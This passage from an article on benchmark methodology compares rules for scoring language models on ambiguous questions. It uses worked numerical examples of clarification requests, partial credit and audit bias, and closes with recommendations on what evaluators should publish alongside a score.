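| Key alone | 152 / 200 | 76% | Choosing the key's reading and answering it correctly | Correct answers to other readings |
| Any reasonable reading | 166 / 200 | 83% | A correct answer to any listed reading | Whether the model chose the reading the asker meant |
| Ambiguous questions excluded | 140 / 170 | 82.4% | Correct answers to clear questions | How the model handles ambiguity |

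Suppose a second model does equally well on the clear questions, but matches the key on 24 of the ambiguous ones and is right under another reading on two. It scores 82% under the key alone, six points above the first model, but the two models tie under the other two rules. The second model's answers will be more useful if the key's readings are what most people mean, but if those readings are one annotator's guesses, the model may only have learned to guess like the annotator.

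A third model is equally good on clear questions but replies to every ambiguous one with a question about which reading the person means. It scores 70% under either of the first two rules because it never answers the 30 ambiguous questions. Many people would prefer it to the other two.

Haas and colleagues' scoring penalizes this model less. Their grader marks a response such as "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know". The final score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. For the third model these are 70% and 82.4%, which gives 75.7%, almost the same as the first model's 76%. Under this rule, the model loses little by asking for clarification but gets no credit for it.

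Their grader also gives no credit for listing several candidate answers without choosing one. This rule stops a model from getting credit by listing guesses, but it would also reject a response that named both actors and the film each was in. The rule is reasonable for a benchmark whose editors have removed the clearly ambiguous questions, though on AmbigQA it would penalise one of the best possible responses.

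Accepting any reasonable reading makes a question less informative when there are few possible answers. If a yes-or-no question has two readings with opposite answers, both "yes" and "no" get credit, so the question can't distinguish a good model from one that guesses at random. On a four-option question with two accepted answers, random guessing gets credit half the time.

Excluding ambiguous questions avoids both problems, but the score then depends on who decides which questions are ambiguous. Suppose a stricter definition reclassifies 10 of the 30 as clear, a similar proportion to Lee and colleagues' relabelling. If the first model matched the key on four of those 10, its score falls from 82.4% to 80%. An evaluator who looks at the answers first could also exclude only the 18 ambiguous questions on which the model missed the key. The score would then be 152 out of 182, or 83.5%, higher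 than under any of the rules in the table. Evaluators should therefore settle the list before they see any model's answers.

An evaluator who knows how often askers mean each reading can also give partial credit, though few benchmarks have this information. Suppose 60% of people mean the key's reading of each ambiguous question and 40% mean the other. The first model's 12 correct answers under the key's reading then count for 7.2 points, its 14 under the other reading count for 5.6, and its overall score is 76.4%.

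### What to publish beside the score

The most useful addition to a score is the counts behind it. For the first model, these are 140 correct out of 170 clear questions, and 12, 14 and 4 for the ambiguous ones. Readers can use these counts to calculate the score under all three rules. Requests for clarification and responses that cover several readings need separate counts, because otherwise they look like failures to answer.

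Readers also need evidence that a question is ambiguous. For each ambiguous question, the evaluator can publish an unambiguous version for every accepted reading, along with its answer. The evaluator should state how many people judged the questions, how often they agreed, and whether they had seen the answer key or the models' answers. If the evaluator changed a key, publishing the old and new versions with the reason lets others challenge the change.

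The report should also explain how questions were chosen for inspection. An audit that covers only the questions a model missed can raise that model's score by correcting the key in its favour, while leaving in place any faulty keys the model matched. Questions that nobody could settle can be scored separately, as Zhai and colleagues' uncertain set allows.

Confidence intervals don't capture any of these choices. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 76% is about six points either way. In the example, accepting any reasonable reading instead of only the key's moves the score by seven points without changing any answers.
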